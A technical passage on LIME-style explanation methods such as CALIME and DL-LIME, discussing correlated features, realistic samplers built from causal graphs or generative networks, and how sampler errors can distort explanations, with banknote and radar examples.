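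Features in neighbouring groups are also usually correlated. Suppose each reading in a series has a correlation of 0.9 with the next, 0.81 with the one after that, and so on. If an analyst averages the readings in segments of ten, the averages of neighbouring segments still have a correlation of 0.52. A regression can handle this much more easily than 0.9, but replacing one segment independently can still create a sudden jump at its boundary. Larger groups reduce the correlation further but make the explanation less specific.

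One compromise has two stages. The analyst first uses realistic samples to find the important groups of features, then changes one member of an important group at a time while holding the others fixed. The second stage is meant to identify which of these features the model uses, and it requires unrealistic inputs for only those few features.

### Dependence on the generator

A realistic sampler adds a second model to the explanation, and its errors can be mistaken for properties of the model being explained. CALIME's causal discovery assumes that no unmeasured factor influences several columns, that the dataset is not a biased selection, and that columns don't influence each other in a loop. For banknotes, it inferred that entropy causes variance, which causes "curtosis". All three are measurements of the same digital image, so the image is a more natural common cause, although Cinquini and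 Guidotti consider the inferred order true to the physical process. With a different causal graph, the sampler would change different columns together, and the explanation could be different.

A generative network doesn't need a causal graph, but Cinquini and Guidotti point out that its samples may not follow the real dependencies. They check realism partly by training a classifier to distinguish artificial rows from real ones. If the classifier succeeds easily, the generator has failed to reproduce some property of the real data. If the classifier fails, that is weaker evidence that the samples are realistic, since a simple classifier may not detect an unrealistic combination of values to which the explained model is sensitive.

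A generator can also make features more strongly correlated than they are in reality. In the radar data, two targets at the same distance can have different costs, partly because the radar spent different amounts of time tracking them. DL-LIME's network doesn't receive those tracking times, and it returns one predicted cost for each set of inputs, so this variation disappears from the samples.

Suppose the predicted cost is proportional to distance, the target is 10 kilometres due east of the radar, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 kilometre. The two coordinates account for about 99.5 per cent of the variance in cost, so the variance of the cost's weight is about 200 times what it would be with independent sampling. Wider noise would reduce this inflation because distance would no longer be nearly linear in the coordinates.

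CALIME's regressions have the same effect when they return a single value for each set of causes. If education were a linear function of age, the two columns would be perfectly correlated and the Lasso could not separate their effects. Adding random error of a realistic size to each predicted value would restore the missing variation with little extra work.
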